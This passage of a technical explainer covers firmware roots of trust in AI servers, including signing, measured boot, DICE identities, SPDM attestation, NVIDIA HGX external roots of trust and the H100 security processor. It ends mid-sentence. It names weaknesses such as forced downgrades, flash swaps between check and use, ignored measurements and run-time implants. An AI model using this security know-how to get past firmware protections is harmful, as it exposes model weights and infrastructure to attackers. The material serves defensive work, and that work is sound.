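# Roots of trust on GPU baseboards and accelerator modules in AI servers

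## Firmware in an AI server and what a root of trust does

An AI server is a computer built around several accelerators, usually GPUs, that together train or run large models. Nearly every sizeable chip in it runs firmware, which is low-level code stored on the device that starts before the operating system or works beneath it. A root of trust is the component that the designers assume behaves correctly and from which all later checks of that firmware start. Some roots of trust are separate security chips on the circuit board, called external roots of trust (ERoTs). Others are on-die security processors, which have their own permanent boot code and sit inside the chip they protect. Either kind can block altered firmware, record which firmware ran, and sign reports of that record for someone outside the machine.

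### The parts of an eight-GPU server

The DGX B300, which NVIDIA sells as a complete machine, is a typical current design. Two Intel Xeon processors on its motherboard run the operating system. A separate tray holds the GPU baseboard, a circuit board with eight GPUs and two NVSwitch chips, which pass data between the GPUs over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. The GPUs have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. Eight network cards in the same tray connect the GPUs to the rest of the cluster, and two more handle storage and management traffic. A baseboard management controller (BMC), on its own replaceable module, lets staff manage the server remotely even when it is off.

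Much of the firmware sits in small flash memory chips beside the processors that run it. In Open Compute Project's *OCP Security Announces Version 1.0 Specs for Root of Trust*, the firmware of the main processor and the BMC lives in such flash chips and loads at boot, while network cards and drives typically store their own. (The Open Compute Project is an industry collaboration, founded by Facebook, Intel and Rackspace in 2011, that publishes open hardware designs.)

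An AI server can have dozens of separate firmware images. A sample inventory for the DGX B300, in NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions*, has 70 entries. Twelve are for power supplies. Eight are for InfoROM records, small stores of board data on each GPU, which an operator cannot update remotely from the GPU firmware image. Seven are for the external roots of trust, so the chips that check firmware have updatable firmware too. The page of the same title for the older DGX H100 lists 66 entries.

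These images come from many companies. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* covers power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, PCIe switches from Broadcom, drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, and network adapters from Intel. (PCIe is the server's main data bus.) Updating the motherboard side from the previous release takes about 85 minutes if the updates run one after another. To know that a server's firmware is sound, its owner therefore depends on many suppliers and on an operator who keeps up with their updates.

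### Why altered firmware matters to an owner of model weights

Flash memory keeps its contents without power. When staff suspect a break-in, they commonly wipe the drives and reinstall the operating system, but neither step changes the flash chip beside the BMC, so altered firmware can survive both. It also runs beneath the antivirus and monitoring programs that might otherwise detect it, and those programs get their information about the hardware largely through the firmware. According to *Firmware Resiliency*, from OpenPRoT, a project that develops open firmware for roots of trust, attackers target firmware because it runs below the operating system.

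Firmware security matters more when a server holds model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The BMC in a DGX B300 offers remote keyboard, screen and storage access, so an intruder who controls its firmware could watch the console or attach a drive. Accelerator firmware is even closer to the weights, because they are normally unencrypted in the chip while it computes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers facing the most capable states, calls for any accelerator that handles the most sensitive weights to run only signed code. It also calls for a root of trust inside the accelerator, with an identity set in hardware and the ability to report on its own state. The standard is meant to protect against attackers who may spend up to $1 billion on an operation.

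Less specialised bodies have reached a similar view. The US standards agency NIST published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. A legal summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, lists firmware integrity and accelerator vulnerabilities among the draft's threats. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists firmware exploitation alongside theft of weights and sabotage of training runs. These documents assess possible threats and do not count how often they have occurred.

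### Hashes, signatures, fuses and version numbers

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any length into a short value. Changing one bit of the file changes the value completely, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same value. To sign a firmware image, the vendor computes its hash and processes that hash with a private key. A device with the matching public key can then confirm that the image is exactly the one the vendor signed.

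The device also needs a way to identify the correct public key. An intruder who can rewrite ordinary flash could replace a key stored there along with the firmware. Chip makers therefore use fuses, tiny elements that the factory or the device can set once and nobody can reset. The fuses commonly hold a hash of the vendor's public key, and permanent boot code in the chip checks the key in flash against that hash.

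Fuses also help against two attacks that signature checks alone cannot stop. In the first, a thief obtains a signing key and can sign images that the device will accept. The vendor needs a way to revoke the key, for example by setting a fuse that marks it as invalid. In the second, an intruder reinstalls an old image to bring back a security hole that the vendor has fixed. The old image's signature is still valid, so the device also checks a security version number. If the flawed image has number 4 and the repaired one has number 5, raising the device's stored minimum to 5 makes it refuse any image with a lower number. Until someone raises the minimum, the old image still loads. Afterward, the operator cannot go back to it, even if the new one has problems.

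The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) gives the fullest account of who holds which key. Its contributors included Microsoft, Google, Facebook and Intel. The specification uses "provisioner" for the party that first equips a device with secrets, usually the manufacturer. The table gives the main entries.

| Key or secret | Where it sits | What it is for | Who may revoke or replace it |
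|---|---|---|---|
| Unique device secret | In the device | Source of the device's other keys | Provisioner only, and not recommended |
| Device identity key | In the device | Signs the certificate of the attestation key | Provisioner only, and not recommended |
| Device attestation key | In the device | Signs reports on the device's state | Device owner |
| Device update key | With whoever authorises updates | Approves critical settings, including the list of accepted firmware-signing keys | Whoever authorises updates |
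| Firmware signing key | With the firmware's signer | Signs firmware images | Firmware's signer |

The update key matters most to a buyer because its holder decides whose firmware the device will accept. Under the specification, the owner can install this key on taking possession, and should do so early because an attacker could otherwise install a key first and approve malicious updates later. The provisioner may instead install an update key and lock it in permanently, which leaves the buyer no say over what code the device accepts.

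### One altered image, three defences

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), the NIST document that most later work in this field cites, divides firmware resiliency into protecting firmware, detecting changes to it and recovering from attacks. The corresponding mechanisms, which people often confuse, are secure boot, measured boot and recovery. An intruder with administrator rights on a server could, for example, rewrite the BMC's flash chip to add a hidden remote login to an otherwise genuine image.

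With secure boot, the root of trust holds the BMC in reset at power-on, reads the image from flash, computes its hash and checks the signature. The extra code has changed the hash, so the check fails and the BMC never starts. The intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered image without the vendor's private key.

Someone with access to the flash chip can still defeat the check by swapping the contents after the root of trust reads them but before the BMC does. The Open Compute Project therefore requires devices to validate firmware in external flash on every read. Devices that run code directly from flash, or that have too little memory to load the whole image at once, are especially vulnerable.

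Measured boot does not stop anything. The root of trust computes the hash of the BMC image, stores it and lets the image run. Each layer of code then measures the next before handing over control. Because a chip has few registers for these values, several measurements usually share one, by this rule:

new value = H(old value || measurement)

Here H is the hash function and || joins two values end to end. The register starts at zero after a reset. If the genuine images have hashes a and b, it ends at H(H(0 || a) || b). The intruder's image has hash a′, so the register moves to H(0 || a′) before the first malicious instruction runs. Later code can add more hashes to the register but cannot restore an earlier value, and finding an input that leads to the expected final value would require breaking the hash function.

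A record of this kind is useful even on a machine that enforces secure boot, because a signature check also accepts an obsolete image, or a test version that the vendor signed but never meant to ship. The measurement identifies the exact image. It can also cover settings. The Open Compute Project requires devices to reveal fuses or switches that open a test port, and suggests including the flash chip's serial number so that swapping the chip changes the measurement. Measurements have to leave out data that changes often and has no bearing on security, because harmless changes would otherwise set off alarms.

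When secure boot rejects an altered BMC image, the server is left without a working BMC, so an intruder who only wanted to halt a training run has already succeeded. A recovery mechanism overwrites the altered image with a good copy from a protected area, checks that copy in the same way, and restarts the controller. The protected copy also has to be kept up to date. If it predates an important fix, the machine either comes back with the old vulnerability or refuses to start because the copy is older than the stored minimum version.

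### Deriving a device's identity from its firmware

A measurement is useful to an outsider only if it comes with proof of which device produced it, but malicious firmware with access to a signing key could sign anything. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) addresses this by making the key depend on the firmware. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that maintains DICE, defines it in a few steps in *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024).

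Each chip has a unique device secret (UDS), for instance in fuses. After a reset, a small piece of trusted code, the DICE itself, has sole access to that secret. It hashes the first measured code (FMC), the firmware that runs next, and combines the hash with the secret to produce a compound device identifier (CDI). Either of two formulas will do:

CDI = H(UDS || H(FMC))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(FMC))

HMAC, a standard way of hashing a message together with a secret key, protects the secret better than the plain hash. The DICE then erases its traces of the secret from memory, blocks access to the secret until the next reset, and starts the firmware, passing on only the CDI. The firmware can use the CDI as the seed for a signing key.

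The result depends on both the chip and its firmware, as a toy function shows. The toy function multiplies the chip's secret by the firmware's hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. For a chip with secret 37 and firmware hash 12, the product is 444 and the result is 40. If the firmware changes and its hash becomes 13, the same chip's result is 77. Another chip, with secret 58 and the original firmware, gets 90. The toy function is insecure because anyone who knows 40 and 12 can work back to 37. With a real hash or HMAC, that calculation is infeasible.

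Malware that replaces the first measured code therefore cannot obtain the old identifier or the keys derived from it. How a verifier, the party or program that checks a device's report, detects the change depends on the design. In some devices, the identity key itself changes and no longer matches the manufacturer's certificate. In others, a lower layer keeps its identity and certifies a new key for the layer above, with the altered firmware's hash included in the certificate. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes the second pattern, in which the manufacturer certifies a key unique to the device, and that key certifies another specific to the firmware image. If a bug leaks the key of one firmware version, the repaired version has a different key, and verifiers can stop accepting the old one.

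Nothing measures the DICE itself. The Trusted Computing Group allows manufacturers to update it, but says that updates should leave the CDI unchanged and that customers must inherently trust the update process. Anyone who obtains a leaked CDI may be able to impersonate the device. The Open Compute Project recommends that each device generate its own secret, but notes that provisioners often prefer to create secrets outside the device and inject them, which is faster but leaves a moment when someone else could copy them. It requires provisioners to report which method they used.

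### An attestation exchange

In attestation, a device sends signed measurements to a verifier. Devices inside a server usually do this using SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, which became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). SPDM defines the messages, and the Open Compute Project sets out a procedure for using them. The combined exchange runs as follows.

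1. The platform finds out which devices are present and what each supports (GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS). Devices should be able to answer within 15 seconds of receiving power, even while the platform holds the main data bus in reset, so that the questions can come before the device joins the machine.
2. The verifier fetches the device's certificates (GET_DIGESTS, GET_CERTIFICATE) and checks the chain from the attestation key up to the provisioner's root key.
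3. The verifier sends a challenge with a nonce, a random number that it uses only once (CHALLENGE). The device signs a response. Certificates are public, so an impostor can present a copied chain, but it cannot produce this signature.
4. The verifier requests the measurements with a fresh nonce (GET_MEASUREMENTS) and checks the signature over them. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying a good report recorded last week.
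5. The platform assembles an inventory of devices, identities and measurements, and may compare it with reference values, the published measurements that a device in a good state should report.
6. The platform decides whether to admit the device, repair it, isolate it or disable it.

The challenge is optional in SPDM but required in the Open Compute Project's procedure. That procedure makes comparison with a list of expected devices and values optional. This is a weakness because a valid signature shows only that a genuine device produced the values, not that they match the expected ones.

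Real products follow this pattern but lag somewhat behind the specifications. NVIDIA (2025) documents the commands above, with signed measurements, for its networking devices under SPDM version 1.1, while the Open Compute Project's profile calls for 1.2 or higher.

Google's account from May 2024 gives an example of this decision. The job scheduler is the verifier. Each machine stores a signed policy that lists every root of trust it should contain, the firmware version each should run and the measurements expected at every boot stage. The scheduler checks that the policy is authentic and still in force, then sends its nonces. The BMC only carries the messages. It can lose them but cannot forge the signatures, so a compromised BMC cannot make a compromised GPU appear sound. Machines that pass receive short-lived credentials, which they need for most useful work on the network. If a machine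 fails, it gets no customer jobs, and an automatic repair system tries to reinstall its software.

Google reports that most failures come from bugs in software updates, not from attackers, which makes strict enforcement expensive. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one wrong signal can lead an operator to reject hardware worth millions, and that a large AI supercomputer has almost no spare parts. Operators will be tempted to record failures and carry on, but the same article says a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs reports that nobody reads.

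### What a passing report leaves open

A report that matches its reference values proves that a particular device started particular firmware, but not that the firmware is secure. The Open Compute Project's *Common Security Threats* lists both firmware with exploitable flaws and devices with known but unpatched flaws as threats, and a correctly signed image can have either kind of flaw. Attestation helps mostly after the vendor has shipped a fix, when the operator can use it to find the machines that still run the old version.

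The report also doesn't show that the device's memory has stayed unchanged since boot, because devices measure code before it runs. An attacker who then exploits a bug, for example with a malformed network message, can place code in working memory without changing the flash, and the next report will contain the same hashes as the last. The Open Compute Project asks for fresh measurements on every request and says that devices should record run-time changes such as newly loaded firmware or an opened debug mode. Those rules catch changes made through the device's own functions, but an exploit that bypasses these functions may leave no entry. A restart removes the implant unless it was also written to storage, but the bug remains and the attacker can exploit it again.

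A verifier may not check every measurement in a report. In its instructions for checking reports from several of its external roots of trust, NVIDIA (2026) tells verifiers to ignore measurements that have no published reference value. A change that affected only those measurements would therefore pass verification.

Finally, a check against reference values depends on who supplies them. For its networking products, NVIDIA both vouches for the devices and supplies the values against which customers check them. This arrangement is sensible when the concern is a thief or a careless operator. It offers much less protection against a government that orders a supplier or cloud company to install a modified build, since that build can come with matching reference values. The Trusted Computing Group concedes that in such a case an opaque hash is meaningless unless an audit or a public copy of the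 software backs it. An owner who places model weights on rented machines can verify that the firmware is the version the supplier named, but still doesn't know what the firmware does without such an audit.

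## NVIDIA HGX baseboards: an external chip that checks firmware in flash

HGX is NVIDIA's name for the eight-GPU baseboard that it puts in its own DGX machines and sells to other server makers. On the version for the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, an external root of trust (ERoT) controls the flash chip that holds each GPU's boot firmware. It checks that firmware before the GPU starts and governs later changes to it. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists the Hopper baseboard's management specification only by its document number on the company's partner portal, so outsiders depend on firmware update guides, a forum thread and independent research.

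### Parts with a documented ERoT

The sample inventory in NVIDIA's DGX H100 firmware guide (2024) has 66 entries, 17 of them for ERoTs (15 on the baseboard and 2 on the motherboard). The table matches the ERoTs to the parts they protect.

| Part | What it does | Firmware entries | ERoT entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | Run the model | 8 | 8 |
| NVSwitches | Pass data between GPUs | 4 | 4 |
| HMC | Manages the baseboard | 1 | 1 |
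| FPGA | Reprogrammable logic chip on the baseboard | 1 | 1 |
| Baseboard PCIe switch | Routes PCIe traffic | 1 | 1 |
| Baseboard PCIe retimers | Restore PCIe signals that weaken along the way | 8 | None listed |
| Host BMC | Manages the whole server | 1 | 1 |
| Host firmware (BIOS) | Starts the main processors | 1 | 1 |
| Motherboard PCIe switches and retimers | Same functions as on the baseboard | 4 | None listed |
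| Power supplies and small logic chips | Power and basic board control | 8 | None listed |

The other twelve entries are InfoROM records for the GPUs and NVSwitches. The HMC appears in the raw listing as "HGX_FW_BMC_0", a name that is easy to confuse with the host BMC on the motherboard.

A part marked "None listed" may still be protected, because the inventory covers firmware that has its own version number, and many protections have none. The H100 GPU's on-die root of trust, for example, checks firmware at every start but has no entry. The Astera Labs retimers may verify their own firmware in the same way, or another chip may do it for them. NVIDIA's guide doesn't make this clear.

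Owners of model weights have reason to ask the supplier about the retimers, because PCIe traffic passes through them. Confidential computing treats the PCIe links as untrusted, and encryption is supposed to protect the data that crosses them. Without confidential computing or some other encryption, weights travel to the GPUs in readable form.

All fifteen baseboard ERoTs in the sample run the same firmware version, so an operator can update them together, but a flaw in that version would affect every ERoT on the board. The two motherboard ERoTs run a different series. NVIDIA's *Version 1.0.0*, the notes for the first DGX H100 firmware release, already lists the two series separately, so the ERoTs were present from that release. The motherboard pair is evidence only about the DGX, because a company that builds its own server around an HGX board supplies its own motherboard and host BMC and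 may protect them differently.

### The CEC1736 and the boot sequence

NVIDIA's update guides call the chip only "ERoT". Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University identify it as the CEC1736, a Microchip security microcontroller, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a study of confidential computing on an eight-GPU H100 server. They start from a forum answer that refers to a "CEC EROT" and do not report opening a board to inspect the chip. NVIDIA supports the identification in its documentation for BlueField, a line of network cards with their own processors, where it tells users to read the "CEC firmware version" from an inventory entry named ERoT.

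Microchip's *CEC173x Trust Shield Family* also recommends the part for processors, including graphics processors, that start from external SPI flash, which is memory on a simple serial bus. Microchip's *CEC173x Trust Shield and Secure Boot* (2024) describes the power-on sequence, which is as follows when applied to an H100 GPU.

1. The ERoT powers on before the GPU and runs boot code from its own permanent memory, which nobody can rewrite.
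2. It holds the GPU in reset and disconnects it from its flash chip.
3. It copies the GPU's firmware image from flash into its own internal memory and checks the signature there.
4. If the signature is valid, the ERoT releases the GPU from reset, and the GPU begins to load its firmware.
5. If the signature is invalid, the ERoT can check a backup image and use that.

On an H100, the GPU then checks the firmware again. Permanent boot code in its on-die Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts first, authenticates the FSP's firmware before running it. The rest of the GPU's internal boot chain runs after that.

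The ERoT checks a copy of the firmware in its own memory, but the GPU later reads directly from flash, so an attacker could try to swap the flash contents between steps 3 and 4. Microchip sells features to counter this. It announced that the CEC1736 protects SPI flash while the system runs and filters commands on I2C and SMBus, the slow buses that chips use for management. In a later announcement, Microchip says that monitoring the flash bus helps protect firmware both when the chip checks it and when the processor uses it.

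These are features of the chip, and a board maker can configure them. NVIDIA's inventories identify the ERoT firmware only by version number, which doesn't show whether it is Microchip's standard firmware or NVIDIA's own, or whether bus monitoring is on. The second check reduces the risk for the GPUs, since the FSP authenticates its firmware as it loads. Public documents don't confirm that the HMC or the FPGA has an equivalent check.

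The ERoT also covers only firmware stored in flash. A large part of the H100's firmware arrives later from the host. Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA's driver places firmware in ordinary host memory for the GPU System Processor, the controller that manages the GPU's resources, and has the FSP start that firmware. The GPU checks those images internally. An ERoT report that matches its reference values therefore does not cover this firmware, so a verifier also needs the GPU's own attestation.

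### Why NVIDIA checks GPU firmware twice

In a 2024 thread about the H100's security processors on NVIDIA's forum, a developer noted that a separate chip looks redundant if the GPU has its own root of trust that does the same work. The reply gave the most direct public explanation of the design. Gu and colleagues describe the person who replied as an NVIDIA engineer, which is the main reason to treat the answer as informed, but an informal reply carries less weight than a specification.

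The engineer's main reason was that the ERoT already controls the flash chip, including what can be written to it during updates, so it makes sense for the ERoT to also read and authenticate the contents at startup.

The ERoT can also sign a report on its own firmware and the contents of the flash. It provides this attestation out of band, over the server's management connections instead of through the operating system, so a data centre's infrastructure team can check the flash without using the customer's software or trusting the host's. The GPU's own attestation normally goes through NVIDIA's driver, often inside a customer's virtual machine.

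The engineer also confirmed that the FSP's firmware is checked twice, and called the ERoT the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first. But the engineer accepted that someone could reasonably call the FSP's boot code the root of trust if they consider it equivalent in function and security. The answer also describes the boot chain as beginning with the ERoT "if present", which implies that some Hopper products lack one, so some H100 cards may not have the protection found on an HGX board.

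The second check helps most against a mistake in permanent boot code, which a manufacturer cannot repair after the chip ships. If an attacker found such a mistake in the ERoT, the GPU would still reject an altered FSP image. If the mistake were in the GPU, the ERoT would normally stop the altered image at power-on, although an attacker with physical access might be able to bypass the ERoT and send the image directly to the GPU. The two chips come from different companies, so one design error is less likely to affect both.

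The second check helps much less when bad firmware has a valid signature. A flawed release that NVIDIA has signed will pass both checks, and a malicious image signed with stolen NVIDIA keys may pass them too. Separate keys for the two checks would make theft harder, but neither the forum answer nor Gu and colleagues' paper establishes that NVIDIA uses them.

### Updates and the two firmware slots

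An operator starts an update with NVIDIA's command-line tool or through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, the operator needs a firmware package, the host BMC's network address, a user name and a password (both "admin" in the sample commands). Anyone who obtains working credentials can start an update, so the signature check has to stop them from installing altered firmware.

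The clearest account of what happens next is NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, which covers the switch tray of a later system, the GB200. Each ERoT there has two slots for its own firmware and two for the firmware of the chip it protects. The active slot holds the image that the chip last booted, and the inactive slot holds a second copy. An update from version 1 to version 2 goes through these stages:

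| Stage | Slot A | Slot B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Version 1, active | Version 1 |
| New image written and authenticated | Version 1, active | Version 2 |
| After a successful restart | Version 1 | Version 2, active |
| After the background copy | Version 2 | Version 2, active |

If the transfer fails halfway, version 1 is still intact in slot A. Once the machine has started successfully from version 2, a background copy replaces version 1 in slot A. Until then, the spare copy is still version 1, including any vulnerability the update was supposed to fix.

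HGX boards appear to work the same way. NVIDIA enabled the ERoT background copy for the DGX H100 in host BMC release 23.09.20. NVIDIA's *Firmware Update Steps* now tells operators to confirm that the copy has finished before restarting the machine, so the exact order on HGX may differ from the one described for the GB200.

The copy can take several minutes. In a sample run in NVIDIA's *Background Copy for Targeted Components*, written for GB200 and GB300 racks, the tool polled a BMC's two slots for nearly seven and a half minutes before they matched. NVIDIA's reference values assume that both slots hold the same image, so an operator who attests a machine right after an update, before the copy finishes, may see false failures that disappear without any repair.

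Other failures also have innocent causes. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for the DGX B200 describes GPU updates that stop with a critical "verification failed" message because the firmware's data structures changed between releases. The remedy is to install an intermediate version first. Staff who see such messages regularly may start to ignore them, including one caused by a real attack.

Older firmware is a more serious concern. NVIDIA's DGX H100 guide explains how to force a downgrade with a tool option that skips the usual version comparison. An intruder with BMC credentials might use this option to reinstall a vulnerable release, unless the release is below the minimum security version number stored in the ERoT. The guide does not give that number. On the B200, NVIDIA says operators cannot roll back retimer firmware after installing bundle 26.07.1. It calls this a design limitation and does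 not present it as a security measure.

Updates also interrupt work. Operators have to flash the whole GPU tray rather than a single GPU. NVIDIA estimated 11 minutes for the tray in an early-2024 release, but tells operators to stop all GPU activity first, including NVIDIA's own monitoring command. New GPU firmware takes effect after a power cycle, but new ERoT firmware takes effect only after someone unplugs every power supply or cuts the power with a remotely controlled outlet. Until then, the machine can have a repaired ERoT image in storage while the ERoTs still run the flawed one. An operator in the middle of a long training run has a reason to put this off.

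### The HMC and its link to the host BMC

The HMC manages the baseboard in roughly the way the host BMC manages the server. It tracks the board's parts, collects their readings and helps update them. A separate controller lets NVIDIA sell the same board to companies that use different host BMCs.

In NVIDIA's procedures, the operator sends requests to the host BMC's Redfish address and names a target on the baseboard. The host BMC then contacts the HMC, the baseboard's controller, on the operator's behalf. The target "HGX_0" stands for the whole GPU tray, and a request for "HGX_ERoT_BMC_0" returns the state of the ERoT that protects the HMC. According to NVIDIA's release notes, host BMC release 24.01.05 fixed a fault that could stop the host BMC from detecting the HMC after the host BMC restarted.

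The link also depends on the server's power state. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on HGX H100 updates explains that iDRAC, Dell's host BMC, by design does not list the baseboard when the server is off. Updates attempted then fail because the inventory check finds no board. Even with out-of-band management, staff therefore may not be able to examine the baseboard of a server that is switched off.

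Update packages and ERoT reports both pass through the host BMC, so an intruder who controls it could block or hide them but could not forge a signed report. On a DGX H100, the host BMC and the HMC each have an ERoT. These ERoTs protect the controllers' flash, but they don't prevent an attacker from exploiting vulnerabilities in the running controllers.

The ordinary firmware inventory is much weaker evidence than a signed report. NVIDIA warns that the host BMC can in rare cases report wrong versions for the GPU tray while the machine is starting. NVIDIA's sample output for the DGX B300 lists a PCIe switch as up to date even though the installed and packaged version numbers differ. The inventory is good enough for planning maintenance, but a verifier needs the signed measurements to decide whether a machine should receive model weights.

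### Changes on the B200 and B300 boards

The B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper. Public evidence on the B200 board is poor. The sample inventory in NVIDIA's DGX B200 guide lists the same fifteen baseboard ERoTs as the H100, but it repeats the H100's version numbers, including GPU firmware in the 96.00 series. NVIDIA's release notes for the B200, *Version 25.04.1*, list 97.00. NVIDIA probably copied the sample from the older guide, so it cannot show how many ERoTs a B200 board carries. The release notes do confirm ERoTs for the host BMC and host firmware.

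The B300 sample has its own part names and version numbers, and differs a good deal from the H100's:

| Baseboard part | ERoT entries, H100 | ERoT entries, B300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | None listed |
| NVSwitches | 4 | 2 |
| HMC | 1 | 1 |
| FPGA | 1 | 1 |
| PCIe switch | 1 | Part not listed |
| Network chip that manages NVLink | Part not listed | 1 |

The number of NVSwitch ERoTs drops from four to two because the number of switches does. The GPU entries may be missing because NVIDIA left the check of GPU flash to the on-die root of trust, or because it kept an external chip that the inventory does not list separately. The double check described for Hopper is therefore undocumented for the B300, and a buyer who relies on it would need to ask NVIDIA.

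The B300 board also carries eight ConnectX network chips. Each has its own firmware, but none has an ERoT entry, and again the inventory cannot show what the chips check internally. The update procedure has changed less. NVIDIA still updates the ERoTs along with the rest of the B300's GPU tray and tells operators to confirm the background copy.

### Signing keys for server makers and customers

The CEC1736 could accept keys from someone other than NVIDIA. Microchip says the equipment maker customises how the chip authenticates images. For an HGX baseboard that is NVIDIA, and its public guides describe no way for buyers to make that choice themselves. The contents list of NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide*, updated in July 2026, includes procedures for updating ERoTs, resetting the BMC and forcing downgrades, but none for adding a signing key. Dell distributes HGX firmware in its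 own update packages, but this does not mean Dell can sign the images inside them. Large buyers may have private arrangements.

NVIDIA issues the attestation certificates for its ERoTs and explicitly does not support certificates from anyone else. This rule covers the identity an ERoT uses to sign its reports and does not by itself determine who may sign firmware.

Customers download firmware packages marked "prod-signed", but an error log in the H100 guide shows an attempt to install one marked "dbg-signed", presumably a debug build. The update failed at the host BMC's ERoT, and NVIDIA advised trying again. The log does not show whether the ERoT rejected the debug signature or failed for some other reason. Debug firmware often has fewer restrictions than a finished release, so a buyer has good reason to ask whether production boards always refuse it.

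The Open Compute Project's specification lets an owner take control of the list of accepted signing keys. NVIDIA documents no such option for HGX. An AI developer that wants its servers to run only one audited firmware release can decline later updates and compare the ERoTs' reports with the audited version. But it has no documented way to make the ERoTs reject a newer release that NVIDIA has signed.

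## The root of trust inside NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs

The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) is the H100's on-die root of trust, and it checks the GPU's firmware after the ERoT does. It starts from permanent boot code as soon as the GPU has power. It runs independently of the host's processors, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. By the time a driver loads, the FSP has finished its own secure boot and is ready for commands. Blackwell GPUs also have an FSP.

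NVIDIA built up these protections over several generations. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper, traces them from the V100, which authenticated its boot firmware. On the T4, NVIDIA also encrypted the firmware so that attackers could not easily search it for flaws, which presumably hinders independent researchers too. Ampere systems added the ERoT, and Hopper added confidential computing. The updated white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), says that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The firmware inside the GPU is closed, so outsiders test such statements mainly by studying the drivers that communicate with it.

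### The Ampere boot chain and its replacement

On Ampere GPUs, the generation before Hopper, a security processor called SEC2 starts the chain. Its permanent boot code runs a program called the Booter, which loads the resource manager, the main firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP). The chain also depends on a program stored in the VBIOS, the GPU's boot firmware in flash. After a reset, this program verifies firmware and then loads code onto several of the GPU's controllers, according to *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* in the Linux kernel documentation. The driver must extract the code and run the stages in the right order.

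| | Ampere | Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent boot code | In SEC2 | In the FSP |
| Next program | Booter, on SEC2 | First mutable code, which the FSP verifies |
| Last stage | Resource manager, on the GSP | Resource manager, on the GSP |
| Driver's part | Extracts code from the VBIOS and manages each stage | Waits for the FSP, then sends it one message |

"First mutable code" (FMC) is the first program in the chain that NVIDIA can change after making the chip. Gu and colleagues use this name, while the Linux kernel documentation expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller". "First mutable code" is more likely, because the H100's internal processors are RISC-V designs and Falcon was an older NVIDIA family.

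### The driver's message and the unexplained key check

The kernel documentation and Gu and colleagues' study together give the following sequence for a Hopper GPU.

1. The driver reads a status register repeatedly until it shows that the FSP has finished its own boot.
2. The driver unpacks the first mutable code and the resource manager, which normally ship with it, and places them in ordinary host memory.
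3. The driver sends the FSP a "Chain of Trust" message with the memory address of the first mutable code, a SHA-384 hash, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature. The message also gives the address of the GSP's boot settings and the location of a region in GPU memory for firmware services.
4. The FSP copies the first mutable code, verifies its signature and starts it.
5. The first mutable code copies the resource manager into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it on the GSP.
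6. The FSP returns a success or error code to the driver.

In steps 4 and 5, the GPU copies each image from host memory before checking it. An intruder who controls the host can rewrite host memory at any moment, so if the GPU checked an image there and copied it afterward, the intruder could swap the image in between. Because the GPU makes the copy first, later changes in host memory should have no effect.

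The public key in step 3 arrives in the same message as the signature it verifies. An attacker could sign a malicious image with their own key and send the matching public key, so the FSP needs an independent way to recognise NVIDIA's key.

No public source explains how the FSP authenticates the public key it uses to verify firmware signatures. The Linux kernel documentation says only that the FSP verifies the signature "against the provided public key and hash". The kernel driver reads the hash, key and signature from the firmware file itself. Gu and colleagues report that the FSP validates NVIDIA's signatures but do not describe how it authenticates the key.

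Chip vendors usually store a hash of their key in fuses. Caliptra, an open design for on-die roots of trust, has a 384-bit fuse register for this hash, according to the CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains it. NVIDIA's Jetson chips, which go into robots and other small devices, authenticate boot code with keys stored in fuses, according to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*. The company very probably does something similar in its data-centre GPUs, because otherwise any host could load its own firmware. But there is no public information on how many signing keys an H100 accepts or how NVIDIA would revoke a stolen one.

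Hopper uses version 1 of the message and Blackwell uses version 2, according to a driver patch by Hubbard (2026). The signature size also differs between the two generations, as Hubbard (2025) confirmed in an earlier exchange about the same driver. The kernel documentation lists RSA with a 3,072-bit key for both, so its description may be exact for only one of them.

The FSP also gives access to settings that change the GPU's behaviour without a firmware update, including memory error correction, the NVLink configuration and confidential computing. Each setting has an active value for the current boot and a persistent value, stored in the InfoROM, for later boots. The operator can switch confidential mode on or off from the host or through the BMC, and the change takes effect after a reset. During that reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until firmware has wiped it. Because the operator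 controls this setting, a customer who rents the machine should check a signed report to confirm that confidential mode is on.

### The fused key and the certificate chain

At the factory, NVIDIA burns the private key of a unique 384-bit elliptic-curve key pair into the fuses of each H100. According to Nertney, NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys all copies of the private key during manufacturing. This wording implies that copies exist outside the chip for a time, so buyers have to rely on NVIDIA's factory controls to prevent anyone from keeping one.

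The GPU signs reports with a firmware-specific attestation key, which its stable, fused identity key certifies. This is essentially the DICE pattern. The GPU derives the attestation key at every full reset by combining its fused secret with measurements of specific firmware.

A verifier needs five certificates to connect a report to NVIDIA, as Gu and colleagues found by intercepting them:

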